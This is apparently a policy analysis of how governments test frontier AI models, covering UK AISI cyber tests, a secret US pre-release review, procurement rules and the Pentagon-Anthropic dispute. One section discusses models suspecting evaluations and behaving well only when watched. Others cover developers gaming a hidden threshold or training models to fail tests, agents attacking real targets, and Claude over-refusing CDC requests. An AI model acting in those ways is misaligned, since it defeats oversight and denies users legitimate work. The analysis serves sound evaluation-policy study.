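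These powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026, too late to be used during the alarm over Mythos Preview that spring. It is unclear whether the Commission has used them to evaluate any model, or what access the AI Office has had to the strongest ones. The office has run cybersecurity tests, which Adan and colleagues document, but others designed them. Without people who can test models, the office can make little use of its legal right to access them.

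The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The AI Office may therefore have its strongest rights over models that outsiders can already buy. For a model that never leaves the company, Britain or the United States could in practice get more access through voluntary arrangements than Europe gets under the Act.

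### Washington and the British testers

The weakness of voluntary access became obvious in early September 2026, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI. The company wrote that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access. On 9 September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

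On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

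The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the request, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Butcher's article and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relied on the Telegraph, so neither independently confirms the reversal. The institute's testing of unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic in November is better evidence.

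Outsiders could not easily tell who had decided to withhold Mythos 5.1. Butcher writes that a White House order prompted Anthropic's decision, but the decision was public two weeks before anyone reported the order. The White House may have made its request privately before then, or Anthropic may have acted first for its own reasons, but the effect on UK AISI was the same either way.

Stan notes that Bloomberg calls the institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. It had its funding, staff and test networks throughout, but these could not replace access to the model. Voluntary access required the consent of the developer and, as it turned out, of the developer's government. A British law would have helped only in part. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Mythos 5.1 was not on sale there, and an American company would probably obey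 the US government before the British one.

The dispute probably did less damage than the headlines suggested. The three models of 22 September were on sale, so the institute could test the public versions as a customer. It had also paused its most dangerous cyber tests in August because AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people during one of them. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing could resume only around the start of October, after the institute tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. Testers' own mistakes can delay independent testing by weeks, as can a developer's refusal.

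### What the British tests found

With its access restored, UK AISI could run a test that no developer had designed. Its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path for models to find, and its defences followed many of the practices security experts recommend.

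Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the main results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Besides running well-known hacking tools, the newer models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired tools of their own, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

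Twelve successes in a row are good evidence of a success rate above about 78%, but only on this network and under these conditions. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the models had their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not describe the public versions. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended.

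The setup error makes the results less impressive, but it probably doesn't fully explain them. GPT-5.6 Sol may have had the same advantage, and it still failed every time. Repeating the runs with the error corrected would be a cleaner test, but the institute can do that only while it still has suitable versions of the models.

The results supported OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models had reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber ability. This finding is independent because the models could have failed on the British network, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, if OpenAI had overestimated them. The agreement between the two judgements is less informative than the test itself. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its launch, so OpenAI may have known the results when it announced its rating.

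Twelve runs of the test at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price would cost about $2,000. Most of the expense was five months of skilled work on a network that both Astra models solved the first time the institute tried them on it. Henry de Zoete, who leads UK AISI, said the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". The institute can still use Zero Energy to compare models' speed and cost, but GPT-6 Astra already succeeds every time, so success rates can't show any further improvement. The institute will have to keep building harder networks, and each may be out of date by the time it is ready.

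### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a greater problem for alignment tests, which measure what a model chooses to do, than for hacking tests, which measure what it can do. A model cannot pretend to have broken into a network that records every step, but it can avoid doing something bad while it thinks someone is watching.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company. They also studied how well the models could distinguish tests from real use, and whether they tended to do so.

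In monitoring work from December 2026, UK AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a badly aligned model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it suspects nothing, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a fraction *s* of cases, the chance that testers catch it at least once in *n* independent cases is

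1 − (1 − 0.1 × (1 − *s*))ⁿ

If the model never treats a case as a test, testers need 29 cases for a 95% chance of catching the behavior. If it treats 96% of cases as tests (*s* = 0.96), they need about 750. A hundred cases would then catch the behavior only a third of the time, and a clean result would be weak evidence of how the model behaves outside tests.

The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way. A model can consider that something might be a test without concluding that it is one, and it may behave well for other reasons. Testers also need to know how often the model has the same thought in ordinary use. If it did so 96% of the time there too, and responded in the same way, its behaviour in tests would be a fair sample of its ordinary behaviour. The developer and its customers hold most of the records of ordinary use.

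Deeper access offers a partial remedy. Researchers can run a model on many situations that look like tests and many that look real, average its activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in the model's activations that roughly corresponds to "this is a test". They then remove some of that direction while the model works:

new activations = old activations − *k* × (average in tests − average in real use)

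where *k* sets the strength of the change. If the model begins to misbehave when its apparent suspicion falls, its earlier good behaviour was partly a response to the test. Researchers need to compare the result with equally large changes in random directions, because any strong interference can make a model act strangely. They may also have isolated something other than suspicion, such as the neat writing style common in test questions.

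Apollo Research (2026), a company that evaluates models for signs of deception, argues that outside evaluators need white-box access for this reason, and that governments may otherwise struggle to verify claims about loss of control. It cites the testing of Mythos Preview, in which researchers steered the model's internals in this way. Apollo has an interest in getting more access, and three of its staff co-authored Casper's 2024 paper. The argument has still become stronger since 2024, when the main promise of white-box access was to find faults more efficiently. Evaluators may now need it to tell whether a good result in an alignment test means anything.

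### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Car regulators faced a similar problem a decade earlier. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with a "defeat device", software that recognised the official emissions test. The test followed a set pattern of driving on rollers in a laboratory, which the software detected from signals such as the car's speed, steering wheel position, engine running time and air pressure. The car used its full pollution controls when it detected a test but cut them back on the road, where it emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs.

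The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars in real traffic. The group hoped to show that American diesels were clean. The engineers fixed portable instruments to the exhaust pipes and drove the cars around California, and one of them to Seattle. In 2014 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. A BMW generally stayed within the limit.

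The regulators had designed the laboratory test and could run it themselves, but it failed because the car could recognise it. The engineers never saw Volkswagen's software, so in Casper's terms they had only black-box access, but they succeeded by testing the car in ordinary driving with their own instruments. This suggests that outsiders don't always need to look inside a system. For a released model, a large sample of its real work might reveal more than a brief look at its activations.

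Taking such a sample from an AI model would be harder. A car emits nitrogen oxides on every journey, and an instrument can measure them, but a model's worst behaviour may be rare, and sabotage can look like an honest mistake. Volkswagen's engineers also wrote their software deliberately, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests without its developer intending it. The test results may then mislead the developer as much as the government.

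Volkswagen first blamed the excess emissions on technical faults and recalled cars to update their software, but further tests by California's regulator still found too much pollution. The company admitted to the defeat device in September 2015, after American regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation. UK AISI has no similar power to withhold approval from a model. The engineers got their cars without Volkswagen's help, but UK AISI can't get an unreleased model without the developer's help, and such a model is in ordinary use only inside the company that built it.

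## Classified security reviews before release

On 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Part of the order creates a classified review of how well a frontier model can hack, which takes place before the model's release. The test's contents are meant to be secret, unlike those of the emissions test that Volkswagen programmed its cars to recognise. Volkswagen could do this because it knew exactly what the test involved.

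### What the order provides

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for reviewing models.

The benchmark measures a model's cyber abilities, and a model that reaches a certain threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the cybersecurity agency. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but have no duty to publish anything.

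Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered model. If it is, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Trusted partners are organisations that get a model early so they can use it to secure important systems, as the members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing did.

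The section ends by ruling out any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks pushed for this clause and resisted officials who wanted a compulsory scheme. Sacks also secured the 30-day window, shorter than the one discussed in May.

Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that handed over the invented model Heron three days before releasing it to partners would still comply with the order. The period counts back from the planned release to partners, so a model that only the company's own staff use never triggers it. The benchmark covers only hacking, so if the NSA decided that Heron was not a covered model, officials would have learned nothing about whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

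### Who controls which part

| Decision | Who makes it under the order | How the other side can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to take part | The developer | The government has other legal powers over the company |
| Which version to submit, and when | The developer | Officials can ask for a different version or more time |
| What the benchmark contains | The government | The developer may see the tasks if they run on its computers |
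| Where the threshold lies | The government | The developer can try to infer it from past verdicts |
| Whether a model is covered | The NSA's director | The developer can argue its case in private |
| Who gets early access | Both | Each can propose or resist a name |

The government has full control over how the tests in these reviews are designed, and the NSA has some of the world's best hackers to design them. If Heron's developer had badly misjudged the model's abilities, that mistake would not carry over into the NSA's results. By the definition of independence used so far, the review is much better than reading a system card.

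However, the developer has to ask for the review, and a company that believes Heron is mediocre at hacking has little reason to do so. Suppose that 100 models exceed the threshold, that developers suspect this of 80 and submit them, and that the NSA identifies 95% of those it receives. The government would then find 76. A perfect test would raise the total only to 80, because developers would not submit the 20 models they had misjudged. Companies could solve this by submitting every large model they train, but the order does not require them to.

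It is also unclear what officials see when a company first asks whether its model is covered. The order provides for access to covered models, but officials need to know a good deal about a model before they can decide that it is covered. At that stage, the NSA may be comparing the company's own test results with a secret threshold.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that participating companies may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and earlier tests. If officials have the time and staff to ask these questions, they could learn things they could not discover by querying the model alone.

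### How voluntary the review is

Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive on two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access to both worldwide. *Complaint* (2026), by Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, describes the legal basis as an export-control power that officials had never used to control access to an AI model. Mythos 5 returned first to trusted partners whom the government has not named. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. The same month, OpenAI agreed to limit its new models to partners the government had vetted.

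The order's clause against licensing applies only to its own section, so the bureau kept its powers under other laws. Any developer deciding in July whether to volunteer for a review knew that the government had recently cut off a competitor's best models within an afternoon. High participation would be poor evidence that companies felt free to refuse. This pressure may be an advantage for a government worried about depending on developers' goodwill.

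Officials also gained influence over who receives new models. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that the government now had to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and for OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two anonymous sources disagreed.

The agencies finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August. In *The White House says its AI framework is done*, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that officials went through the final version on 4 August with selected companies, which agreed to it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would see the details. American allies,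 researchers and other developers would have to guess at them. As a result, almost no one who might check on the reviews knows their rules.

The public knows about the contents only from anonymous sources. Axios reported that the reviewed model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, that several offices would share the review, and that employees would have limited access to the model for the 30 days. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), which collects such reports, adds that the framework covers closed models whose advanced capabilities could threaten national security, but apparently does not clearly define either condition.

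Limiting employees' access would help keep the model the same while officials tested it. But a company whose engineers relied on Heron could lose up to a month of the work they did with it, so it would have a reason to use the model internally for as long as possible and submit it for review only when it was ready to sell.

Models with downloadable weights are exempt, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The Daily Signal reported the same week that officials were considering whether to include them. The exemption makes some sense, because such models were less capable than the best closed ones and anyone can test them after release. But if an open model turns out to be dangerous after thousands of people have copied its weights, its developer can't withdraw it as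 it could a closed model. A review before release would therefore be more useful for an open model than for a closed one, if an open model ever reached the threshold.

### The lawsuit over the framework

An unnamed White House official told reporters on 3 August that the framework was unclassified, but "that doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Four days later, Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the text, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the scheme. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a software-flaw clearinghouse that the same executive order created and the White House launched in July. The group sued four agencies on 1 September.

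*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right then wrote to the president asking for the framework's publication. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the letter's two lead organisations, accepted the aim of making AI safe but wanted the review process to be public. The government soon produced 132 pages of records, which *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described as revealing the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy narrowed its request in mid-September.

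On 30 October, the government withheld everything that remained. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it did so despite an agreement with the group in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's list of the records:

- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July.
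- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May, includes discussion of legal authority.
- Twenty-eight messages to AI companies, totalling 46 pages, identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The government argues that releasing the framework could cause "grave damage to national security". It cites an exemption that protects only classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Either the government classified the framework after the official spoke, or the official was wrong. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

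The government justifies withholding the 28 messages by arguing that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted to the national cyber director. This suggests that developers propose partners from among their customers and officials then clear them, which would fit both the order's reference to joint selection and CNBC's account of a White House veto. If so, the government's choice starts from a list that developers supply. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that should get access to advanced tools, and many of these are unlikely to be prominent customers of a frontier developer. The first message dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was complete, so officials were clearing partners before they had finished the rules.

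### A test that developers have not seen

The best argument for a classified benchmark is that a developer cannot prepare for it. Public test questions leak into training data, sometimes by accident, and a model may then score well by remembering the answers. In this review, a company that wants to avoid a month's delay would instead prefer Heron to score just below the threshold, and it could train the model to fail or refuse the kinds of task being tested if it knew what they were.

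Keeping the threshold secret also helps, because developers then can't aim for a result just short of it. The NSA could also include real, unpatched flaws in widely used software. This would make its test more realistic than any public benchmark, which can't include such flaws without revealing them to attackers.

However, the tests become less secret as they are used. If they run on the developer's computers, the company can record every question. Even without seeing the questions, it can work out the threshold from the verdicts. Suppose Heron's developer has its own hacking score from 0 to 100, which closely tracks the classified one, and several versions of the model to choose from. It submits a version that scores 50. If the NSA decides that this version is not covered, the threshold must be higher, so the company next submits one that scores 75. Each verdict halves the range in which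 the threshold could lie, and after five verdicts the company knows it to within about three points. Developers are unlikely to be this methodical, and the NSA could move the threshold. But companies release new models every few weeks or months, so they would collect verdicts anyway.

Classifying the tasks would also not prevent a frontier model from detecting that it is being tested. Even if it has never seen the tasks before, it can detect that a network has no real users.

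### Mistakes behind closed doors

UK AISI disclosed that a setup error had given models extra access in its Zero Energy test, so readers could judge how far to discount the results. If the NSA made the same error, only people with a security clearance could notice it.

A mistake in a benchmark is more likely to be found if more specialists study it. Suppose each specialist has a 10% chance of spotting a particular mistake. Five working separately would find it 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41), and fifty would find it more than 99% of the time. Real specialists share training and habits, so fifty would do less well than this, but still much better than five. Some mistakes, such as a scoring program that marks successful break-ins as failures, are easy to make and can completely change a verdict.

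If the NSA wrongly decides that Heron is a covered model, the company will probably dispute the decision because it delays the release. The company has no reason to object if the NSA wrongly decides that Heron isn't covered, and nobody else knows enough to do so. A secret review is therefore likely to get much better at correcting excessive caution than dangerous oversights, even if everyone involved is honest.

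The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and that this concentrates authority with no outside experts to catch errors. The order's wording leaves some doubt, because the determination it assigns to the director could mean setting the threshold, judging each model, or both. But the order names nobody else to judge individual models, so the federation's reading is reasonable.

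Many agencies both write a standard and apply it, often with good results, because the people who wrote it understand its purpose. This is safe when courts, competitors, journalists or an appeals board can see both the standard and the decision. Here no outsider can see either, and the order explicitly gives no one a right to enforce it in court. The federation's objection is therefore strong, but mainly because of the secrecy. If the NSA director published the scoring method and a summary of each verdict, the combined role would be much less worrying.

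The order does require the director to consult other officials, who might catch some mistakes. But they all work for the president, and some of their agencies have been weakened. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the Trump administration has cut the cybersecurity agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. It also describes a politically motivated purge of the NSA's leadership in 2025.

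The federation wants federally funded research centres to act as outside assessors and wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. It accepts that an extra assessor would take money and time, and time is short because the whole review lasts at most 30 days.

### How much needs to be secret

The case for keeping the benchmark's tasks secret is very strong. Publishing them would ruin the test and might reveal flaws in real software or the NSA's own methods of attack. The case for keeping the threshold secret is nearly as strong. Protect Democracy accepts this, and its lawsuit does not seek the classified benchmark or the thresholds.

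There are also decent reasons to hide the names of trusted partners. A foreign intelligence service that wanted early access to a powerful model could use a list of partners to find and attack the one with the weakest security. The companies' customer lists are commercially sensitive as well. But partners get weeks or months to use a model that their competitors lack, and an organisation the government has turned down may not know why. Publishing the selection criteria would partly address these concerns without naming the partners.

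It is much harder to see what an attacker would gain from knowing how a developer applies, how long each stage takes, who hears a dispute or which law authorises the scheme. The government has explained in legal terms why it is withholding the seven-page document, which may contain technical details that would change this assessment. If so, officials could publish a version without those details, but they maintain that no part of the records can reasonably be separated and released.

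The secrecy also hampers safety work elsewhere. Independent evaluators can't tell whether the review tests for the kind of behaviour that led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Protect Democracy contrasts the government's silence about its rules for preventing such failures with the disclosures that followed that attack. Within about six weeks, the public had a 37-page report from OpenAI and a separate analysis by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, based on about 1,300 transcripts.

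Secret results are also hard to share within government. California and New York have to enforce their own laws on frontier models, but their officials have no right to the NSA's findings. An NSA reviewer may know that Heron can break into a power company while a state official reads in the developer's summary that the risk is low. The Congressional Research Service also points out that concentrating sensitive information about models in federal systems would make those systems a target.

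### The civilian testing centre

The United States also has a civilian body, CAISI, that could in principle publish its findings. CAISI has testing agreements with five developers, but its role in the order is small. The order only requires the lead agencies to consult the commerce secretary through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

ABC News reported in November that the centre has only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Inventing a test costs far more than running it, as UK AISI found with Zero Energy, so a centre with a small budget is more likely to reuse questions that developers already know.

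In April, the centre's new director lost the job within days of being hired. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and members of Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

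Some people see an advantage in the new reporting line, since a centre close to the president may get more attention and money. That is plausible, and its current funding of ten million dollars is small. Critics worry that officials could soften or bury the centre's findings to please the technology industry. If that happened after the centre had stopped publishing, outsiders would have no earlier report to compare with the official version.

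OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This is slightly uncomfortable for a public body, because OpenAI is both one of the companies it tests and among the more prominent advocates for its budget. The request is not evidence that OpenAI has captured the centre, since a developer may sincerely want a competent tester.

### Independence from the president

The NSA's review is fairly independent of developers once the agency has a model. Its independence from the president needs a separate test, which is whether the agency would have reached the same judgement if the White House had wanted a different one. Outsiders have no way to assess that.

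If Heron is released, outsiders can't tell whether the NSA found nothing alarming, or whether it found that Heron is a covered model and the White House waived the usual precautions because it likes the company. If officials hold Heron back, outsiders can't tell whether the model is dangerous or its developer is out of favour. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before and that the public should not trust it blindly. The group is suing the government, so its account is one-sided, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that political favour could plausibly affect these decisions.

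One reasonable reply is that national security decisions belong to elected governments, and that a president who gets them wrong answers to voters in a way that a company's chief executive does not. But voters can hold a president responsible only for decisions they know about. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding by the NSA or CAISI, though a secret process would leave little evidence if someone had.

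Classified reviews may still be worthwhile for a country's own officials. A cabinet secretary who can see the NSA's results knows more about Heron's hacking abilities than one who has only the system card. The benefit is smaller for Congress, the states and allied governments, which rely on the White House's word instead of the company's.

One remedy is a second tester that answers to a different government. UK AISI could publish results that contradict an American verdict, even if it never saw that verdict. But September's request to withhold new models from the institute reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which also holds the unpublished framework.

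## What governments learn as customers

A government that buys a frontier model can learn about it without waiting for the developer to invite it or for a classified review to produce results. American agencies have bought these models on a large scale since 2025, and what they learn depends heavily on the rules for buying them.

Most of these rules come from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. Its *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) replaced a Biden-era memorandum and covers contracts that agencies have put out to tender since the end of September 2025. In December 2025, the office's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) added requirements for large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These requirements lapse after two years unless the office extends them.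 The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) applied them to the department's own contracts.

The December memorandum implements an executive order against "woke AI", so it deals mainly with whether a model is truthful and politically neutral, and much less with the harm the model could do. Neither memorandum binds purchases for national security systems, which include the computers the military uses for intelligence and command.

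### From documents to daily use

An agency that wants a model to summarise benefits claims must ask the vendor for a system card or similar document, user guides, a way to report bad answers, and an acceptable use policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model. The agency can request more, such as the results of the company's tests for political bias, but where practicable it should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's weights. Developers publish most of the basic documents anyway. Many agencies buy through resellers, and the Office of Management and Budget accepts that what these agencies learn will depend on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

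Before the agency can run Heron, one of its officials must authorise the system. For cloud services, officials usually rely on the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which lets many agencies reuse one security assessment. The provider normally pays an accredited assessor to check several hundred controls, such as who can reach the data and how the service encrypts it. Since 2025, a faster route called 20x has replaced much of the written evidence with automated checks. These assessments concern the service that holds the agency's data, so a service could pass every check even if its model gives terrible advice or can break into a power company's network.

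The agency is most likely to learn something new when it tries the product. Agencies must test products before choosing one, to the greatest extent practicable, and their contracts must let them test again regularly, such as every three or six months. For an independent evaluation, an agency must use data it defined itself and should keep that data from the vendor. If Heron's developer had overstated how well the model summarises claims, the agency would probably find out, so its judgement on that question would be independent. But an agency may also let the vendor run the tests, as long as the agency watches closely and, if practicable, gets enough detail to repeat them.

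| Step | What the agency gets | Whose evidence it is |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Use policy, system card, user guides | The vendor's |
| Security authorisation | An assessment of how the service protects data | An assessor's, usually paid by the vendor; officials review it |
| Trial | Results on the agency's own tasks | The agency's, using the version the vendor offers |
| Contract | Rights to test, and perhaps notice of new features | None yet, but it determines what the agency can check later |
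| Monitoring | Repeat tests and users' complaints | The agency's, or the vendor's if the agency lets it run the tests |

The contract rules are weakest on updates. Agencies "should consider" requiring notice of new features, and the office encourages them to require each new version to meet a standard before it goes live. An agency that does neither might test Heron in March and be using a noticeably different version in June.

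These tests also measure only whether a product suits a particular job. The agency that bought Heron for benefit claims has no reason to find out whether it can help someone make a pathogen. Neither purchasing memorandum requires agencies to send their results to the Commerce Department's testing centre, which might have a use for them. A companion memorandum on how agencies use AI gives the public a little more information. According to the National Law Review, it requires agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their uses and to stop or pause high-impact ones that do not meet minimum requirements. High-impact uses are those that largely determine important decisions about matters such as people's rights, benefits or safety.

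### What daily use can reveal

Customers' main advantage over testers is that they use a model much more. Suppose 5,000 officials each ask Heron 20 questions a day, and one answer in 100,000 contains a serious fault. Such a fault will appear about once a day, but a test of 1,000 questions would have only a 1% chance of revealing one. Even if the officials notice and report just one fault in 20, the agency will receive a report roughly once a month.

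Ordinary use can also show how a model's safeguards affect legitimate work. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The agency was using the commercial version of Claude rather than Claude Gov, which is for national security customers. Customers' knowledge is limited because two agencies that both use "Claude" may have quite different products. An official who has used Claude Gov for a year may know little about how the public version responds to a dangerous request, and even less about a model that Anthropic has not released.

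A paying customer can insist on things that a tester with voluntary access can only request. Agencies can require documents as a condition of payment and end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. This can give them some enforceable rights to information years before a legislature passes a law, though how much a vendor will accept depends on how much it wants the business.

### Nearly free models

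In 2025 several vendors wanted the US government's business enough to offer their products for almost nothing. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, negotiates with suppliers on behalf of all agencies under a programme called OneGov. That August, OpenAI offered ChatGPT to each federal agency for $1 for a year, and Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1. Google followed at 47 cents an agency, and xAI soon afterwards at 42 cents.

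These prices were good for taxpayers in the short run and let agencies compare several models at almost no cost. They also let the companies' products become part of officials' daily work before anyone had to decide what those products were worth. If the agency in the example built Heron into its claims software, and moving to another model would cost $3 million, it would keep Heron even after finding a fault that cost it $2 million. A manager who expects this has less reason to look for faults. Claimants might lose far more than $2 million, but their losses would not appear in the agency's budget.

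The Office of Management and Budget tries to limit agencies' dependence on any one supplier by requiring contract terms that make it easier to move data and switch to another. But an agency may still hesitate to publicise a fault in a product it chose, particularly if its leaders have praised the purchase.

The conflict is sharper when the buyer also oversees the company or tests its models. In July 2025, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The two agreed to explore using the company's models in public services, and OpenAI agreed to share more technical information with UK AISI, which is part of the same department. The memorandum is not legally binding, so it gives the department weaker rights than an American purchase contract would. It may still bring UK AISI information that the institute has no power to demand.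 But a damaging finding about OpenAI would also embarrass the institute's own department. There is no public evidence that this conflict has softened the institute's work. In the United States, separate agencies buy and test models, though they all answer to the president.

### The Pentagon's view of Claude

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was an unusually well-placed customer. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025, the General Services Administration and the Pentagon authorised Claude at the highest levels of cloud security for unclassified work, and in July Anthropic won a two-year agreement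 with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million.

Once Anthropic had delivered a model for use on the Pentagon's systems, it could not change the model, shut it down or see what officials asked it. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each new model before using it, and Anthropic did not run or supervise those tests. This gave the Pentagon more freedom than testers have when a model stays on its developer's computers.

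But the court learned most of this from a declaration by an Anthropic executive, Thiyagu Ramasamy. The Pentagon did not dispute his account of Anthropic's lack of access, and it relied on his description of the department's own testing. Its official record of why it considered Claude a risk did not discuss the tests. After two years as a customer, the department evidently had a great deal of experience with Claude but used very little of it in the decision.

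The dispute began over two terms in Anthropic's usage policy. The company let the military use Claude for purposes such as offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It had no technical means of enforcing either limit. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked it to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI made possible.

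Amodei's claim about reliability came from the developer, but the Pentagon could have checked it. It had the model, military experts and a place to run tests, and good results would have been a strong reply. Instead, the two sides argued mostly about who should decide. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said no vendor would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

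Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

Civilian agencies were not very locked in to Anthropic. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days for removal. Agencies left when the president insisted, despite low introductory prices, but they might not leave over an ordinary fault.

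### When the negotiator assesses the risk

The government's entire written rationale was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The Pentagon's regulations assign such risk assessments to the under secretary for intelligence. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract language, writing "I think we are very close here".

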